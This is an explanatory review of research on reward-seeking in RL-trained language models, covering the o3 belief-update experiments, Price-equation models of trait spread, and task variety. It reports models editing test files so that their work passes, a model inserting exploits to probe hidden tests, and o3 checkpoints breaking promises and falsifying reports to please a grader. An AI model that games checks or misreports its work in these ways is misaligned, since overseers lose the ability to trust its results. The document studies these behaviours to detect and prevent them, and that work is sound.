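Verifiable rewards leave less room for over-optimization, but passing tests is still a proxy for doing the task. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that the safety group Redwood Research trained with RL on coding problems. Any solution that passed the unit tests earned the reward, and both models learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems.

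Models from the leading companies show related behaviour. In June 2026, the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to find out what a hidden test suite contained. Anthropic found that Claude Fable 5's internal representations of easily exploited environments differed from those of other environments, and that this difference grew over training. The model's unwritten reasoning about graders also grew. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its training reward fell, so the representation was helping it score.

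These cases show that programmatic checks do not prevent the problem, but they do not establish a curve like Gao's. A model that learns to edit the tests can get full reward without improving at the task, so its true performance need not rise smoothly to a peak and then decline.

### Testing whether o3 followed its grader

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether RL makes a model more inclined to do what it believes the grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking. When the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave alike, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them. The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader and measured how its behavior changed.

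The researchers wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, and fine-tuned the model on them. In one set, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite, and in a second set the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only what the grader and the users like, never how an AI model behaves, so the model cannot copy the behavior from them. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt, which would have been easier, because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

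The documents describe a grader and users with opposing preferences, which removes an ambiguity the researchers found in early trials. A model that learns only that the grader likes a certain style may adopt it because it infers that users like it too. If the model also learns that users dislike the style, that inference can't explain why it adopts it.

The preferences concerned three harmless choices in Python, such as single or double quotation marks. For a style f, the measure is

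$$\Delta_f = \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants } f) - \operatorname{logit} R(\text{grader wants the opposite})$$

where R is the share of programs in style f, the logit is the logarithm of the odds, and the other authority always wants the reverse of what the grader wants. A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Each checkpoint required 36 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of six pairs of authorities, three styles and two directions. Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned these models from four checkpoints of one o3 training run. That run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

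Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the three other authorities grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three changed little, so the later models had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving broken promises, but smaller and mixed on two other sets of tasks.

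A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish its task only by using it. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and the other set swapped the two preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
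|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

With about 300 attempts per condition, even the early gap is about four standard errors from zero. The standard error reflects only chance variation between attempts, not variation between fine-tuning runs. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying a report.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before the documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task. Only the belief that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much, which suggests that it had already been acting as if the grader rewarded finishing the task.

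### How far the o3 evidence reaches

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of gpt-oss-120b to please a known authority. The method identified that authority in nearly every comparison, except that the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four test sets. Redwood's models, which had learned to edit tests, provided an independent check. On short Python tasks, the average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the test-editing version. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was only 2 points for the original and 15 for the test-editing version.

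All four o3 checkpoints trained on the same documents, so differences between the documents cannot by themselves explain the growth, even though they could make the grader seem more persuasive than the users. A later checkpoint might absorb the documents better, or reason for longer and so have more chances to recall them. The researchers examined these explanations and found that none accounted for the result.

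The main limitation is that all the evidence of growth comes from one RL run of one model family. Most of the tasks were also short and simple, and the models did not always recall the documents while working. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, there might be none, or the fine-tuning might not have worked.

### How a rare behavior spreads

In December 2026, van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research introduced Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for explaining why some traits grow during training. Described in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, it quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can test arguments they had mostly made in words. The team verified the framework across RL pipelines and models. They aim to find the pressures behind misaligned traits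 and remove them, instead of correcting the behaviour afterwards.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, work on the same question with an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970. Give each answer a score s for how strongly it shows a trait, and let T be the average score. Let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Then

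$$\Delta T = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s) + \mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$$

The covariance, called selection, is positive when the update favors answers that show more of the trait. The other term, called transmission, covers changes in the score of a given answer. It is zero for traits readers can judge from the text, because a flattering answer is equally flattering whichever checkpoint produced it. It can be nonzero for traits researchers measure inside the network, since training may change how the model represents them.

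For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the selection term becomes

$$\Delta p = p(1-p)(\omega_1 - \omega_0)$$

where p is the share of answers with the trait, and ω₁ and ω₀ are the average values of ω for answers with and without it. If p is zero, nothing can grow. If updates do not favor the trait, ω₁ equals ω₀ and its share stays the same. And when p is small, each step adds little, as with the rare tokens in the analysis by Yao and colleagues.

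Take an invented exploit that appears in one answer in 10,000, and suppose that every update raises its odds by 1%.

| Step | Share of answers with the exploit | Expected number in a test of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.05 |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1 |
| 600 | 3.8% | 19 |
| 900 | 44% | 218 |
| 1,200 | 94% | 469 |

Although the pressure is the same throughout, a 500-answer test at step 300 would miss the exploit 37% of the time. The KL divergence would not reveal it then either, because the exploit contributes only 0.004 to it at step 300, compared with more than 8 at step 1,200. The early phase may take even longer in real runs, because in Cheng and colleagues' training equation the growth of a rare strategy depends on the square of its probability.

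Soubki and colleagues use the term "trait hitchhiking" for cases where a trait grows or shrinks in this way even though the reward does not target it. To test their equation on a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from a user, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of hints that were correct varied across runs, from 10% to 90%.

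They then gave the model 512 questions with wrong hints and measured how much changing the hint changed the answer. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. With four options, such hints are right at least twice as often as a guess, so following them earned more reward in training than guessing. The changes the equation implied closely matched those the researchers measured directly.

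These runs lasted only 100 updates, so an unwanted behaviour can appear quickly if the model already shows it often and training strongly favours it. Short runs are most likely to miss behaviours that start out rare or that bring only a small advantage.

### Why variety may favor general strategies

Trait Selection Decomposition implies that, at fixed compute, training on more varied tasks should favor strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A model that guesses what a grader checks can use the same approach in programming, mathematics or customer service, while a trick for one kind of puzzle helps only with that kind of puzzle.

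The effect can be large. Suppose a narrow trick and a general strategy each gain 1% in odds from every update on a task where they apply, and a run has 1,000 updates. If all the tasks are of one kind where both apply, both multiply their odds by about 21,000. If the run divides its updates evenly among ten kinds of task and the trick applies to only one, the trick gains from 100 updates and multiplies its odds by 2.7. The general strategy still multiplies its odds by about 21,000, so it could overtake the trick even from a starting frequency several thousand times lower.

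*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a toy model of reward-seeking, reaches a similar result. In the model, enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, however rare it is at the start. The boundary between runs where it dominates and runs where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. One reader points out in a comment that this result depends on updates in one environment carrying over to others, and adds that thinking explicitly about reward might also help a model find effective strategies faster, even if it gains little at first.

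Carry-over is the weak point of the argument. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* distinguishes three possible outcomes of training that switches between objectives: the model may learn general strategies, behave differently in each environment it can recognise, or keep replacing one strategy with another. The outcome depends partly on how easily the model can tell the environments apart. The mixed transfer between mathematics and other subjects in the Qwen and Gemma runs is another reason to doubt that carry-over is automatic.

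If the prediction is right, a typical short experiment is limited both by ending early and by usually training on only one kind of problem, while a production run may mix many. Extending a mathematics-only run to 10,000 steps would remove only the first limitation.

### Early measurements as forecasts

Price's equation by itself can only explain a change that has already happened, because calculating ω for an update requires the weights after that update. To predict step 3,000 from step 300, a researcher has to assume that the trait's advantage will stay the same, but it may grow or shrink. For example, editing the tests earns no reward until the model can find the files, and it gives no advantage on problems that the model has learned to solve honestly every time.

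The invented exploit reaches half of all answers after about 930 steps. Starting ten times rarer would have added about 230 steps, while growth in its odds of 0.5% per update instead of 1% would have added about 920. For forecasting, measuring how much the reward favors a behavior can therefore be more useful than measuring precisely how rare it is initially.

Measuring that advantage is difficult for rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in one of every 10,000 answers, a researcher needs about 30,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A researcher can instead prompt the model to show the behaviour and check whether the grader rewards it. This would reveal a loophole early, but not how often the model will find it without being prompted.

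The starting model also matters. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes rich-get-richer dynamics, similar to the Matthew effect that Noukhovitch saw on AIME questions. A forecast based on one starting model may therefore fail for another given the same RL training.

The o3 results give some support to early measurement, because the early checkpoint already sided detectably with the grader in the honesty test. Someone with only that checkpoint could have guessed the direction of the later change, but would have had no reason to expect the gap to grow from 16 points to 78. The choice of measure also matters. On a set of tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints wrote about their graders at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting those remarks would have missed how much more the models' behavior came to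 depend on the grader.

Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training and treating a sudden rise as an early warning that the grader is rewarding something the developers did not intend. No one has tested whether this can detect such a problem during a run, and the full set of comparisons would require fine-tuning 36 models on about 20 million tokens each at every checkpoint. Showing that the measurement can forecast the rest of a run would require a stricter test, in which researchers predict the second half of several runs from the first half and check the predictions. Four checkpoints from a single run are too few for that test.
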